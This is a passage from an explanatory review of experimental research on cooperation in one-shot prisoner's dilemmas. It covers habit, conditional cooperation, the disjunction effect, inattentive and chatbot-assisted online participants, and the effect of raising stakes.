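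Capraro and Cococcioni also found that workers who had taken part in similar studies cooperated more than newcomers, but only under time pressure. They suggest that experienced workers had learned a habit of cooperating on MTurk. On average, experienced workers transferred about 30 percent under time pressure and 29 percent after a delay, while newcomers transferred 20 percent and 27 percent. Three of the four groups thus behaved almost identically, and the finding depends on the 47 newcomers under time pressure, only 14 of whom met the time limit. Earlier studies, in developed countries, had found that experience reduces cooperation under time pressure. The habit hypothesis can accommodate both results, so it is hard to test this way.

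### Teaching people a habit

A more direct test is to give people a habit and see whether they carry it into a new game. Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, had 96 people at Harvard play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with different partners. In one setting, each round had a 7 in 8 chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so cooperating could earn more over time than defecting. In the other, the chance was 1 in 8. Each player earned 4 units if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player earned nothing and the defector earned 5 units in the first setting or 6 in the second.

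Against a partner who cooperates until the other player defects and always defects after that, cooperating throughout a game earned 32 units on average in the first setting, and defecting throughout earned 12. In the second setting, cooperating earned 4.6 and defecting 6.1. Players learned accordingly, and by the end cooperation was common in the first setting and rare in the second.

Everyone then played the same set of one-shot games, none of which was a prisoner's dilemma. People from the cooperative setting gave away more money. In the dictator game they gave 22.7 percent, while people from the other setting gave 9.5 percent. The researchers had adjusted the starting payments so that people from the cooperative setting did not begin these games any richer.

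People from the cooperative setting also expected more from their partners, but this can't fully explain their generosity, because the recipient in a dictator game makes no choice. They might still have wanted to reward people like those they had just played with. So Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the test with 237 American MTurk workers and told them clearly that the recipient was a stranger who hadn't played the earlier games. Workers from the cooperative setting gave 27.4 percent, and those from the other setting gave 16.5 percent.

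The habit explanation also implies that people who think harder should be less affected by earlier games. In the Harvard experiment, the earlier games had a clear effect on the 65 people who got at least one of three trick puzzles wrong and no significant effect on the 31 who got all three right, though both groups are small. The researchers also assigned each of only six sessions to one setting or the other, so one unusually friendly group could have influenced the result. The MTurk version makes this less worrying, at least for the main finding.

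The researchers compared the two settings only with each other, so either the first made people more generous or the second made them less so. But people clearly can carry behaviour from a game where it pays into one where it doesn't, which is better evidence for the habit explanation than the time-pressure studies provide. This is compatible with the results of those studies, because a habit can survive ten seconds' thought.

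### When the second player knows the first player's choice

Defecting pays more whatever the partner does, so expectations about the partner can't explain cooperation on their own. They matter only to a player who also wants to treat cooperators better than defectors, as conditional cooperators do.

Sequential games, in which the second mover sees the first mover's choice before responding, show how many people are like this. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, used the eight payoff tables from the simultaneous games in the last section. Each of 106 American MTurk workers said how they would respond to a cooperator and to a defector, knowing that either answer could determine their earnings.

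On average across the eight games, 38 percent of responses were conditional cooperation, meaning that the worker cooperated with a cooperator and defected on a defector. Another 45 percent were defection in both cases, and 12 percent were cooperation in both cases. The remaining 5 percent were cooperation with a defector and defection on a cooperator, which is hard to explain except as a mistake. In total, workers cooperated with a cooperator 50 percent of the time and with a defector 17 percent of the time.

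Conditional cooperation was not a fixed trait. Across the eight games, only 13 percent of workers were always conditional cooperators, another 13 percent always defected, and nobody always cooperated unconditionally. The other 74 percent changed their approach at least once, partly in response to the payoffs. In the four games where mutual defection paid 400 points, raising the reward for defecting on a cooperator from 600 to 800 reduced conditional cooperation from 44 to 27 percent in one pair of games and from 48 to 35 percent in the other. In the four games where mutual defection paid 200 points, the same increase reduced it by only 3 or 4 percentage points, which could be chance.

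A person who returned cooperation on principle would do so at either price. Someone who dislikes being ahead might not. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a second mover returns cooperation if

β > (T − R) / (T − S).

For the first of those pairs, the threshold doubles from 0.24 to 0.48. Gächter and colleagues also found that second movers were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would cost the first mover more, as this formula implies. But the formula gives similar increases in the games where conditional cooperation barely changed, so it explains only part of what the workers did.

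### When players don't know the partner's choice

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, found that players cooperated most often when they didn't know their partner's choice. In that case 37 percent cooperated, compared with 16 percent of players told that the partner had cooperated and 3 percent of those told that the partner had defected. If people cooperate more with cooperators than with defectors, one would expect the rate for players who didn't know to fall between the other two.

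Simple altruism can't produce this pattern. If T, R, P and S are 25, 20, 10 and 5 points, a player who cooperates gets 5 fewer points and the partner gets 15 more, whatever the partner does. A player with an α above one third therefore cooperates in all three situations, and a player with an α below one third defects in all three. In other games, the α needed to cooperate with a cooperator may differ from the α needed to cooperate with a defector, but the α needed with an unknown partner always falls between them. If players were simple altruists, the cooperation rate with an unknown partner would therefore have been between 3 and 16 percent.

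The same problem affects any explanation in which players care only about how much each player ends up with. If a player prefers to defect against both a cooperator and a defector, defecting is better on average for that player, whatever the odds that the other cooperates. The statistician Leonard Savage called this the sure-thing principle, and psychologists call violations of it in such experiments the disjunction effect.

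Later experiments found a weaker effect. Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang compared the original with two replications and their own experiment in *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects* (2006). One of the replications, Croson's *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games* (1999), asked players to guess their partner's choice instead of telling them what it was. The results, converted into cooperation rates, are as follows.

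| Study | Told, or guessed, that the partner defected | Told, or guessed, that the partner cooperated | Partner's choice unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Croson (guesses) | 33% | 68% | 70% |
| Li and Taplin, 2002 | 17% | 34% | 40% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9% | 16% | 34% |

The rate is highest in the last column every time, but in the two middle studies only by 2 and 6 points.

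Busemeyer and colleagues got a result close to the original with 88 students at Indiana University, who knew they were playing against a computer. But the students always played each payoff table first without knowing the partner's choice, and later in the session knowing it. People often cooperate less as they play more games, as second movers did in the sequential experiment on MTurk, so some of the drop in cooperation may have come from practice.

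The sequential and simultaneous games on MTurk used the same eight payoff tables, so they can be roughly compared. In the sequential games, workers cooperated 50 percent of the time with a known cooperator and 17 percent with a known defector. The 160 workers who played all eight simultaneous games cooperated 49 percent of the time on average, which is at the very top of the range that altruism allows. If each worker's chance of cooperating were an average of the two known cases, weighted by how likely they thought each was, they would have had to think the partner 97 percent likely to cooperate. If they had thought cooperation and defection equally likely, about 34 percent should have cooperated. Different workers played the two kinds of game, so this is only suggestive, but Schneider and Shields's students show something similar. In the game that paid $4 each for mutual cooperation, 37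 percent of the students in one role cooperated without knowing the partner's choice, and 37 percent said they would cooperate if they were sure the partner had.

One possible reason is that uncertainty about the partner confuses people, so more of them choose at random. This would raise a low cooperation rate towards 50 percent, which could explain the 37 percent in the original experiment but not the 70 percent in Croson's.

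Shafir and Tversky think that people often fail to reason through each possibility when they don't know which one is true. They found the same failure in a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. After playing once, 69 percent of people wanted to play again if they knew they had won, and 59 percent did if they knew they had lost. When they didn't know the result, only 36 percent did. Kindness can't explain this drop, because no other player's money was at stake, and neither can random choice, which would not have taken the rate below 50 percent.

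Busemeyer and colleagues modeled the disjunction effect with mathematics from quantum physics, in which a player's belief about the partner and the player's own intention can interfere with each other. The model reproduces their results closely, but they acknowledge that they couldn't test it rigorously because it has four adjustable parameters and they fitted it to only three cooperation rates.

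### Treating one's own choice as evidence

For the prisoner's dilemma, Shafir and Tversky suggested another explanation, which they called quasi-magical thinking. Players may suppose that their partner thinks much as they do and so will probably make the same choice. The real options then seem to be mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and players cooperate because mutual cooperation pays more. Once they learn what the partner has done, one of those outcomes is no longer possible and the reason to cooperate disappears. The thinking is only "quasi" magical because people may act as if their choice influenced the partner without believing that it does.

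How similar would the partner have to seem? Let c be the probability that the partner cooperates if you cooperate, and d the probability if you defect. Cooperating then looks better for a purely selfish player if

cR + (1 − c)S > dT + (1 − d)P.

With the MTurk payoffs of $1.00, $0.70, $0.30 and $0, a player expects to earn more by cooperating when c − d > 0.43. Here c is the chance, in the player's view, that the partner will cooperate if the player does, and d is the chance if the player defects. A player who puts c at 75 percent and d at 30 percent would expect 52.5 cents from cooperating and 51 cents from defecting.

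On Upwork, a selfish player needed a gap of 33 points between c and d to gain from cooperating, which is a lot of similarity to assume. Cooperators' and defectors' estimates of the cooperation rate differed by only 24 points. The comparison is loose because those estimates came from different people, whereas c and d are one person's beliefs. Still, it suggests that assuming similarity could more easily lead someone to cooperate if they already care a little about the partner than if they are selfish.

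Standard game theorists reject this reasoning even if the partner is similar. Switching from A to B doesn't change the partner's choice, so you should assign the same probability to the partner cooperating in both cases. When c and d are equal, defecting always has the higher expected payoff.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that two equally rational people facing the same problem must reach the same answer, so both should cooperate, because mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection. He called this reasoning superrationality. In 1983 he tried the idea on 20 friends and acquaintances, with real money from *Scientific American*. Each sent in a single choice, which counted as their move against all 19 others. A player got $3 from each game of mutual cooperation, $1 from mutual defection, $5 for defecting on a cooperator and nothing for cooperating with a defector.

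Fourteen of the 20 players defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15, whereas everyone would have earned $57 if all 20 had cooperated. The players were Hofstadter's acquaintances, not a representative sample, but many of them were used to abstract reasoning, and most evidently did not find superrationality the obvious answer. Their choices also don't show how many of the six cooperated for Hofstadter's reason.

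### Whether expectations cause cooperation

Cooperators usually expect more cooperation than defectors do, as they did on Upwork, but their expectations may follow from their choices instead of causing them. People may assume that others are like themselves, a tendency psychologists call social projection. Another factor, such as a trusting temperament, could also affect both the expectation and the choice.

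Asking for the guess before the choice doesn't solve this, because a player may already have decided. The question may also change what people do. In Croson's experiment, 70 percent of the players who did not state a guess cooperated. Among those who did, the rate was 33 percent for players who predicted defection and 68 percent for players who predicted cooperation. If half had predicted each, about 50 percent would have cooperated overall, so being made to think about the partner could have lowered cooperation by as much as 20 points. Asking afterwards avoids that effect, but the choice can then influence the guess. Some guesses may mean little whenever they are made, since most workers in the single-game experiment by Gächter and colleagues thought their partner was likely to pick A, whether A stood for cooperation or defection.

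A better method is to change players' expectations and see whether their choices change too. An experimenter could truthfully tell some players about an earlier session in which most people cooperated, and tell others about one in which few did. If the first group cooperates more, their expectations have affected their choices. To test whether choices also affect expectations, the experimenter could decide each player's move by coin flip and then ask for a guess about the partner. Players learn nothing from a coin flip about what similar people would choose, so they should no longer project their own move onto their partner.

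In sequential games, players are told the partner's move instead of having to guess it. Cooperation was higher when players learned that the partner had cooperated than when they learned that the partner had defected, by 13 percentage points in Shafir and Tversky's experiment, 17 in Li and Taplin's and 33 among the MTurk workers. These players could not have inferred the partner's move from their own, so the partner's behaviour does influence many people. In Croson's experiment, where players guessed the partner's move, the gap between those who expected cooperation and those who expected defection was 35 points. It may be larger than the gaps of 13 and 17 because some players based their guess on their own choice, although the experiments also differed in their payoffs and participants.

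Knowing that someone has cooperated is also different from expecting them to, because it removes the risk of ending up with S and may make the player want to return the favour. A player who merely thinks cooperation is likely has neither reason in full, so the 33 points on MTurk may overstate how much a change in expectations would affect cooperation in a simultaneous game.

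## How much recorded cooperation is inattention or misunderstanding

Kindness, habit and expectations can explain a choice only if the player had some idea what the game was, and a researcher can't tell from a click alone whether the player had any idea.

People who click at random cooperate half the time, so rates near 50 percent are the hardest to interpret. If 50 out of 100 people cooperate, perhaps 50 wanted to cooperate and 50 wanted to defect, or all 100 clicked without looking. A group of 20 deliberate cooperators, 20 deliberate defectors and 60 random clickers would give the same result on average. Researchers therefore need evidence besides the choice, such as answers to questions about the payoffs, or choices in a game where one option is plainly a mistake.

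### Workers who could explain the payoffs

In the game published by Horton and colleagues, among the MTurk workers who correctly answered all five comprehension questions, 39 percent cooperated (29 of 74), compared with 54 percent of the other workers (44 of 81). Careless clicking could easily produce the 54 percent, because 81 coin flips come up heads at least 44 times about a quarter of the time.

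The gap between the two groups is 15 points. If understanding and cooperation were unrelated, a gap at least that wide would appear in about 6 percent of samples this size, so the evidence of a link is only suggestive.

The 39 percent is more informative than the gap. Four of the five questions had only two possible answers, so a worker who guessed would get all four right one time in 16. Even if all 81 workers who failed were guessing, only about five of the 74 would have passed by luck. Nearly everyone who passed could therefore say that B would earn them more, and about two in five picked A anyway. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 50 percent.

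Horton and colleagues noted that this figure is close to the 37 percent at Harvard, and took the match as a reason to use comprehension questions on MTurk. But they asked only the MTurk workers these questions, so they were comparing a screened group with an unscreened one.

Some of the workers who failed the questions may have been paying attention. The first question asked which option earns the worker more. A worker who assumed that their partner would probably make the same choice could sincerely answer A. That worker would then cooperate for a reason, but the researcher would count them as confused. The third question asked which of the other person's choices earns the worker more. A worker in a hurry could easily mistake it for a repeat of the first and get it wrong despite understanding the game.

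### Two games with a wrong answer

Rigotti and colleagues found a way to detect inattention without asking any questions. Their participants played two prisoner's dilemmas and two check games in random order, and did not see any results until the end. The table shows what a player earns.

| Game | Both cooperate | You cooperate, partner defects | You defect, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
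| Dilemma 1 | $21 | $2 | $28 | $8 |
| Dilemma 2 | $19 | $8 | $22 | $9 |
| Check 1 | $17 | $12 | $16 | $10 |
| Check 2 | $15 | $16 | $10 | $11 |

In the check games, "cooperate" means the option that makes the players' combined earnings larger, and it also pays the player who chooses it more. Defecting in Check 1 costs the player $1 or $2 and the partner $5 or $6. Defecting in Check 2 costs the player $5 and gives the partner only $1 more. Selfish players and players who care about the total should therefore both cooperate in both games.

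A spiteful player might defect in Check 1, giving up a dollar or two so that the partner loses more. On Prolific, 9 percent of participants defected in Check 1 and 6 percent in Check 2, so there may be a few such people. But mistakes also cost less in Check 1, so careless people would probably make them more often there.

The researchers recruited University of Pittsburgh students, some for a laboratory session and others for a session over Zoom, as well as workers from the three online platforms. All the online workers whose choices they analysed had already answered comprehension questions correctly, but 37 percent of the MTurk workers still defected in at least one check game, compared with 11 to 16 percent in the other four groups.

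For about a third of the participants, the researchers listed defection first instead of cooperation. On MTurk, this raised the share who made a wrong choice in a check game from 31.5 to 47.8 percent, so some workers were evidently choosing whichever option was listed first. Among the students on Zoom, the share rose by 19 points, though only 24 of them saw defection first. The order made no detectable difference in the laboratory or on the CloudResearch list, and the 5-point shift on Prolific could be due to chance.

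Counting wrong choices underestimates inattention, because a person who clicks at random will get both check games right a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore estimated the mix of three types that best reproduced the choices: people who choose at random, people who always take the first option, and attentive people who never make a wrong choice in a check game. In the laboratory, nobody seemed to favour the first option, so the 10.8 percent who made a wrong choice should be three quarters of the random clickers, who would then be 14.4 percent of the group. On MTurk, the estimate is 45 percent random clickers and 11 percent who always took the first option, for a total of 55 percent inattentive (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). This total fits the number of wrong choices better than the 60 percent in the early version of the study.

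| | Laboratory students | Students on Zoom | MTurk | CloudResearch list | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 74 | 74 | 548 | 541 | 385 |
| Wrong choice in a check game | 11% | 16% | 37% | 12% | 12% |
| Estimated inattentive | 14% | 22% | 55% | 16% | 18% |
| Consistently selfish (defected in both dilemmas, cooperated in both check games) | 32% | 27% | 16% | 24% | 26% |
| Consistently cooperative (cooperated in all four games) | 28% | 34% | 30% | 45% | 42% |
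| Cooperation in Dilemma 1 among those with no wrong choice | 42% | 47% | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| Cooperation in Dilemma 2 among those with no wrong choice | 53% | 61% | 62% | 65% | 59% |

Low stakes may have made MTurk workers careless, but they probably aren't the whole explanation, because Prolific and CloudResearch participants faced the same odds of being paid and made about as few mistakes as the laboratory students. Online, only one pair in ten was paid, and for only one of the four games, so each choice had a one in 40 chance of affecting pay. A wrong choice in Check 1 cost an online participant at most 5 cents on average, compared with up to 50 cents for a laboratory student.

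Inattention seems to be concentrated among particular workers. CloudResearch identified 162 of the 548 MTurk workers as members of its approved list, and an estimated 19 percent of those 162 were inattentive. The overall estimate was 55 percent, which implies that about 70 percent of the remaining workers were inattentive. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company has sorted about 165,000 MTurk workers into 100,000 it approves and 65,000 it blocks. Approved workers are therefore about 60 percent of those it has assessed, but they made up only 30 percent of this sample. Either careless workers take part in more studies, or the company had never assessed many of the people in the sample.

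### Correcting a cooperation rate for random choice

If researchers know how many people choose at random, they can estimate how the others behave. Let γ now stand for the share of players who choose at random (and not for the dislike of being behind, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model), and let p be the cooperation rate among everyone else. Then

observed rate = γ/2 + (1 − γ)p,

which rearranges to

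p = (observed rate − γ/2) / (1 − γ).

If 55 percent of players choose at random, as on MTurk (γ = 0.55), an observed cooperation rate of 40 percent means that (0.40 − 0.275) / 0.45, or about 28 percent, of attentive players cooperated. An observed 50 percent means that 50 percent of them did, and an observed 60 percent means that about 72 percent did. Random choice pulls the observed rate towards 50 percent, so the rate understates how strongly attentive players lean towards either defection or cooperation.

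The correction also magnifies sampling error because it divides by 0.45. With 155 workers, the margin of error is about 8 points either way for the observed rate and about 17 for the corrected rate, even if γ is known exactly.

The formula assumes that people who pick whichever option comes first cooperate half the time, which is reasonable only if each option comes first equally often. Many studies always list cooperation first, as option A. If 11 percent of players in such a study pick whatever comes first and 45 percent click at random, an observed cooperation rate of 47 percent would mean that about 31 percent of attentive players cooperated, not the 43 percent that the formula gives. But nobody measured these shares in the older MTurk experiments, and workers may have been more careful then. Rigotti and colleagues cite evidence that the quality of MTurk data fell shortly before the pandemic.

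Correcting for inattention hardly changes the cooperation rates on Prolific. Participants cooperated 56.6 percent of the time in Dilemma 1 and 57.7 percent in Dilemma 2. If 17.5 percent of participants were inattentive (γ = 0.175), the rates among attentive participants were 58 and 59 percent, the same as among participants who made no wrong choice in the check games. Even if every inattentive participant had cooperated in Dilemma 1, about 47 percent of the attentive ones would still have had to cooperate to produce the observed rate, so inattention can't explain why people on Prolific cooperate.

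Inattention and misunderstanding don't seem to explain much of the cooperation on MTurk in this experiment either. Among workers who made no wrong choice, 60 percent cooperated in Dilemma 1 and 62 percent in Dilemma 2. Some of those workers were clicking randomly and got lucky in the check games, and others may have taken the first option throughout. After removing the estimated shares of both groups, roughly 56 to 59 percent of attentive MTurk workers cooperated, about as many as on Prolific. Noise also partly explains why only 16 percent of MTurk workers were consistently selfish, since a worker had to get four choices right to be counted. Among people who passed both check games, the share was 25 percent on MTurk, 30 percent on Prolific and 36 percent in the laboratory.

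### Attentive people who misunderstand

The check games catch people who ignore the payoffs, but someone can read the payoffs carefully and still misunderstand the game. Suppose a player compares only the two outcomes in which both players make the same choice, and makes the choice that leads to the better one. In Check 1 this means comparing $17 with $10, and in Check 2, $15 with $11, so the player cooperates in both and counts as attentive. The same rule leads to cooperation in the two dilemmas, so some of the 42 percent of Prolific participants who cooperated in all four games could have been following it without noticing that defecting pays more in the dilemmas.

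A follow-up study helps to show how many. The researchers gave 125 new Prolific participants and 165 from the CloudResearch list the same four games plus two harsher dilemmas. In the harshest, mutual cooperation paid $14, only $1 more than mutual defection, and a player earned $11 more by defecting than by cooperating against a cooperator, or $8 more against a defector. Someone following the rule would still cooperate, because $14 is more than $13.

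Cooperation was 32 percent on Prolific and 34 percent on the CloudResearch list. On Prolific, 35 percent of participants cooperated in all four original games, but only 18 percent also cooperated in both of the harsher ones. On the CloudResearch list, the figures were 40 and 25 percent. At most about a fifth of Prolific participants and a quarter of CloudResearch participants could therefore have followed the rule throughout. The true shares may be much lower, since some of these people may have cooperated out of generosity.

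Correcting for inattention lowers the Prolific cooperation rate in the harshest game only from 32 to about 28 percent, which is still hard to explain if attentive people cooperate mainly out of kindness. A simple altruist would have to value a stranger's dollar at 67 cents or more to cooperate with a defector in this game, and at $1.22 or more to cooperate with a cooperator. It seems unlikely that more than a quarter of people are that generous, so habit or misunderstanding probably accounts for some of this cooperation.

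### Attentive people who barely respond to the payoffs

Defecting gains a player $6 or $7 in Dilemma 1 but only $1 or $3 in Dilemma 2, and the K index is 0.50 in the first and 0.71 in the second. Based on earlier results from Charness and colleagues, the researchers expected cooperation to be 17 points higher in Dilemma 2. It was 12 points higher in both student groups, 7 points higher on the CloudResearch list, only 1 point higher on Prolific, and slightly lower on MTurk.

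Random choice shrinks any difference in cooperation between the two games, because people who click at random do so in both. The expected rise of 17 points should therefore have shrunk to about 8 on MTurk and 14 on Prolific. Inattention explains very little of the shortfall, especially on Prolific. Participants who could easily spot a wrong choice in the check games didn't react much when defecting became less profitable.

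They did react to a larger change. Cooperation rose by 26 points from the harshest dilemma, where K is 0.05, to Dilemma 2, both on Prolific and on the CloudResearch list. The researchers had expected a rise of 48 points, based on the student data. Researchers who make small changes to the payoffs on Prolific could therefore find no effect and wrongly conclude that people don't care about the payoffs at all.

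### The cost of excluding people

Dropping participants who fail comprehension questions or attention checks is expensive. Based on the costs Rigotti and colleagues report, each attentive participant costs about $6.75 on MTurk, $5.28 on Prolific and $3.85 on the CloudResearch list. MTurk is the cheapest of the three per participant but the most expensive per attentive participant. Strict screening can also exclude most participants. OConnel et al. (2025) checked attention, time taken and consistency, and classified the data from only about 10 percent of 354 MTurk participants and 43 percent of 345 Prolific participants as high quality.

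Excluding people who fail a comprehension quiz can also change the measured cooperation rate. In Snowberg and Yariv's data, people who did better on reasoning tasks defected more often, so a hard quiz may lower the rate by removing people who reason less well, as well as by removing choices made through inattention or misunderstanding. It may also remove people who cooperated deliberately because they expected their partner to choose as they did. The 39 percent rate among MTurk workers who passed all five questions is therefore a good estimate for people who can pass the quiz, but not for everyone who read the payoff table.

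The quiz may also influence the workers who pass it. Having to state that B earns more money draws workers' attention to their own earnings, which could discourage cooperation. The quiz by Horton and colleagues also asked about the other person's earnings, which may have offset this effect.

Misunderstanding is less likely to distort comparisons between versions of an experiment than absolute cooperation rates, provided that the versions don't affect who passes the comprehension questions. *No effects of synchronicity in online social dilemma experiments* (Evans, Kogler and Sleegers, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,238 people on Prolific. About 75 percent of the people in each version answered all four comprehension questions correctly, and keeping only those people left the comparisons unchanged.

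Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend first running a separate baseline study open to many people, then inviting only those who gave good answers to the main study. Researchers then don't have to drop anyone who has already made a choice, so they aren't tempted to pick the exclusion rule that gives the result they like best. But the sample still consists of unusually careful people.

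### Whether the partner seems real

An attentive worker might understand the payoffs and still doubt that there is a partner, since most online experiments match workers only after they have made their choices. A worker who thinks the money goes to nobody has no reason to cooperate out of kindness.

Evans and colleagues tested whether it matters when players are paired and when they learn the result. Each player received 200 points if both cooperated and 100 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 300 and the cooperator nothing. Some participants chose first and were paired later. Others were paired before they chose, after waiting about ten seconds on average. Some of this second group learned the result immediately, and the rest learned it a week later.

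Live matching had no detectable effect on cooperation. The estimated effect was slightly negative, with a margin of error running from a fall of 12 points to a rise of about 3. The researchers had expected an increase because they thought people would feel closer to a partner who was already there. Learning the result immediately made no detectable difference either.

At the end, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they had felt they were interacting with a real person. The average was 5.5, and live matching didn't raise it. A few people wrote to the researchers to say they didn't believe the partner was real. But people who gave low ratings were about as likely to cooperate as those who gave high ones.

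If cooperation were mostly kindness towards a real stranger, people who doubted their partner was real should have cooperated less. Perhaps many people cooperate by habit, without much caring whether anyone is there. Or the question may have measured something other than disbelief, since people can know that a stranger will receive the money and still not feel that they are interacting with anyone. Participants' final choice favours the second explanation. They could keep 50 points or split them equally with the same partner, and 66 percent split them, which would be odd if they thought the partner didn't exist.

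### Scripts and chatbots

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have also had to ask whether answers come from the worker or a chatbot, because anyone can paste in a survey question and copy back the reply. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* notes that MTurk and Prolific both forbid this.

How often participants use language models to write their answers depends heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded the keystrokes and pasted text of 250 Americans who took a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. In the standard version, more than 80 percent of MTurk workers appeared to have used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with fewer than 10 percent of Prolific participants. When the researchers asked another Prolific group not to use AI, they found no sign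 that anyone had. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not independently confirm who had used a language model, but sampling error can't account for so large a gap between the platforms.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* gives a similar figure for Prolific. In three studies with 928 participants between May and July 2025, keystroke records suggest that about 9 percent pasted in or otherwise outsourced their answers, despite measures to deter them. Researchers who don't record keystrokes may not notice such answers. In the survey for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), only 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers reported seeing any that came from a language model.

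Fully automated participants are rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected automated agents in 11 to 16 percent of MTurk cases and 1 percent or fewer everywhere else. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which suggests old-fashioned scripts, since chatbots that the researchers ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific paid for the study, employs two of its authors and has not let outsiders test its detection tool. Prolific has an interest in the result, but Xu and Malkin also found that MTurk was much worse.

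Most bad answers probably still come from careless people rather than bots. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes work by the psychologist Leib Litman, who surveyed MTurk accounts with a record of poor answers between 2018 and 2023 and concluded that they likely belonged to humans.

The figures on written answers are less worrying for the prisoner's dilemma than they sound, because asking a chatbot saves a worker time on a paragraph about drones but hardly any on a choice between A and B. The greater danger is that language models answer comprehension questions easily, so a worker who has understood nothing can now pass a screening quiz and then click at random. A researcher who trusts the quiz will count that click as an informed choice. Games like Check 1 and Check 2 would still catch such a worker,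 unless the chatbot made those choices too.

Scripts that click at random would do limited harm. If they made up 16 percent of a sample, they would move the cooperation rate towards one half, by 8 points at most. An AI agent that reads the payoffs could move the rate in either direction, depending on the model. Researchers also cannot rely on such models to stand in for people. *Homo-silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2025) found that none of four models, all since superseded, reproduced the fall in cooperation that Japanese students had shown as the stakes rose.

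Most of these cooperation rates come from data collected too early for chatbots to have affected them. Horton and colleagues, Capraro, and Snowberg and Yariv all collected their MTurk data before 2020. Evans and colleagues ran their sessions in November 2020 and January 2021, Rigotti and colleagues had their MTurk and Prolific results by July 2021, and Fulker and Riedl surveyed Upwork freelancers in May 2022. Konovalov and colleagues ran their red and blue pill game on Prolific after August 2023. For MTurk experiments published since then, including the single-game study by Gächter and colleagues and the robot games, when the workers played matters more than when the study was published.

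## Whether cooperation falls when more money is at stake

In most of the online games, a player who cooperated gave up less than a dollar, and often only 10 or 30 cents. Perhaps people who cooperate at these stakes would defect if cooperating cost them a day's pay. Binmore allows for this, since one of his conditions for a fair test is that the players earn enough for their choices to matter to them. A simple way to find out is to multiply all four payoffs by the same number, which raises the stakes without changing the relative payoffs.

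### What each explanation predicts

Selfish players who make no mistakes defect at any stakes. Those who sometimes cooperate by mistake should do so less often as the mistake costs them more money. For the MTurk matrix, the cooperation rate predicted by the logit model falls from 47 to 23 percent when the payoffs are ten times larger, and to almost zero when they are a hundred times larger and defecting gains a player $30.

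Simple social-preference models predict no change, because their thresholds depend only on relative payoffs. Players who treat their own choice as evidence about their partner's shouldn't change either, since multiplying the payoffs multiplies the expected earnings from both options equally. The habit explanation makes a less definite prediction. If large sums make people stop and think, Rand and colleagues would expect some of them to notice that defecting pays more, but people might follow a strong habit without thinking about the amount.

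Another possibility is that each person places a fixed value on doing the right thing, say w dollars. In the MTurk matrix, such a player cooperates if w is more than $0.30, the price of cooperating. That price rises to $3 when payoffs are ten times larger and to $30 when they are a hundred times larger, so fewer people cooperate. Unlike the error model, this one allows cooperation well above 50 percent at low stakes, because nearly everyone might give up a few cents to behave decently.

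People could also have both kinds of motive. If k is the number by which the experimenter multiplies the payoffs, a player who values doing right at w and a stranger's dollar at α cooperates when

w > k × (0.30 − 0.70α).

For anyone with an α above 3/7, the right-hand side is negative, so they cooperate at any stakes. Everyone else stops cooperating once k is large enough. Cooperation would therefore fall at first and then level off at the share of people who care enough about their partner. A fall between small and medium stakes wouldn't show that everyone would defect if the stakes were high enough.

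### Stakes in other games

Researchers on MTurk have tested the effect of money mainly with games other than the prisoner's dilemma. In *Economic Games on the Internet*, Amir, Rand and Gal (2012) randomly assigned 756 workers to one of four games, with or without money at stake. Everyone received 40 cents for taking part. Workers playing for money could earn up to another dollar, while the rest learned their score but were not paid for it.

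Making the points worth money did not significantly change contributions in the public goods game, where workers contributed about 68 percent of their points on average. It also made no significant difference in the trust game, in which one player sends money that the experimenter triples and the other decides how much to send back. But in the dictator game, giving fell from 43.8 to 33.2 percent when the points were worth money.

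None of the four games was a prisoner's dilemma. The public goods game is the most similar, but only about 95 workers played each version. If individual contributions had a standard deviation of 35 percent of the starting points, which is plausible when many people give all or nothing, the margin of error on the difference between versions would be about 10 percentage points. Amir and colleagues also compared no money with a little money, rather than a little with a lot. When the points are worthless, giving them away costs no money, and that alone could explain the result in the dictator game.

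In *The Effect of $1, $5 and $10 Stakes*, Raihani, Mace and Lamba (2013) varied the amount of real money at stake in a dictator game on MTurk. The amount had no clear effect on how much the 292 American workers gave. The 282 Indian workers gave away a smaller share of $10 than of $1 or $5. Ten dollars was probably worth more to them than to the Americans, since Indian workers on MTurk report lower incomes. But workers can look at several tasks before accepting one, so the researchers couldn't rule out that some less generous people had sought out the $10 version.

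Raising the stakes fivefold barely changed contributions in a one-shot public goods game with 120 secondary-school pupils in Cape Town (Kocher, Martinsson and Visser, 2006, *Does Stake Size matter for Cooperation and Punishment?*). The pupils contributed 34.4 percent of their money at the lower stakes and 32.9 percent at the higher ones. Those playing for the higher stakes earned an average of 339 rand for the whole session of about two hours, when casual workers in South Africa earned between 5 and 25 rand an hour. With so few pupils, the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point fall in contributions.

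These results are typical. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) summarises the human experiments and describes the effect of larger stakes as usually modest. Contributions in public goods games hardly change, and people dividing money give away a slightly smaller share.

### When the same person faces several amounts

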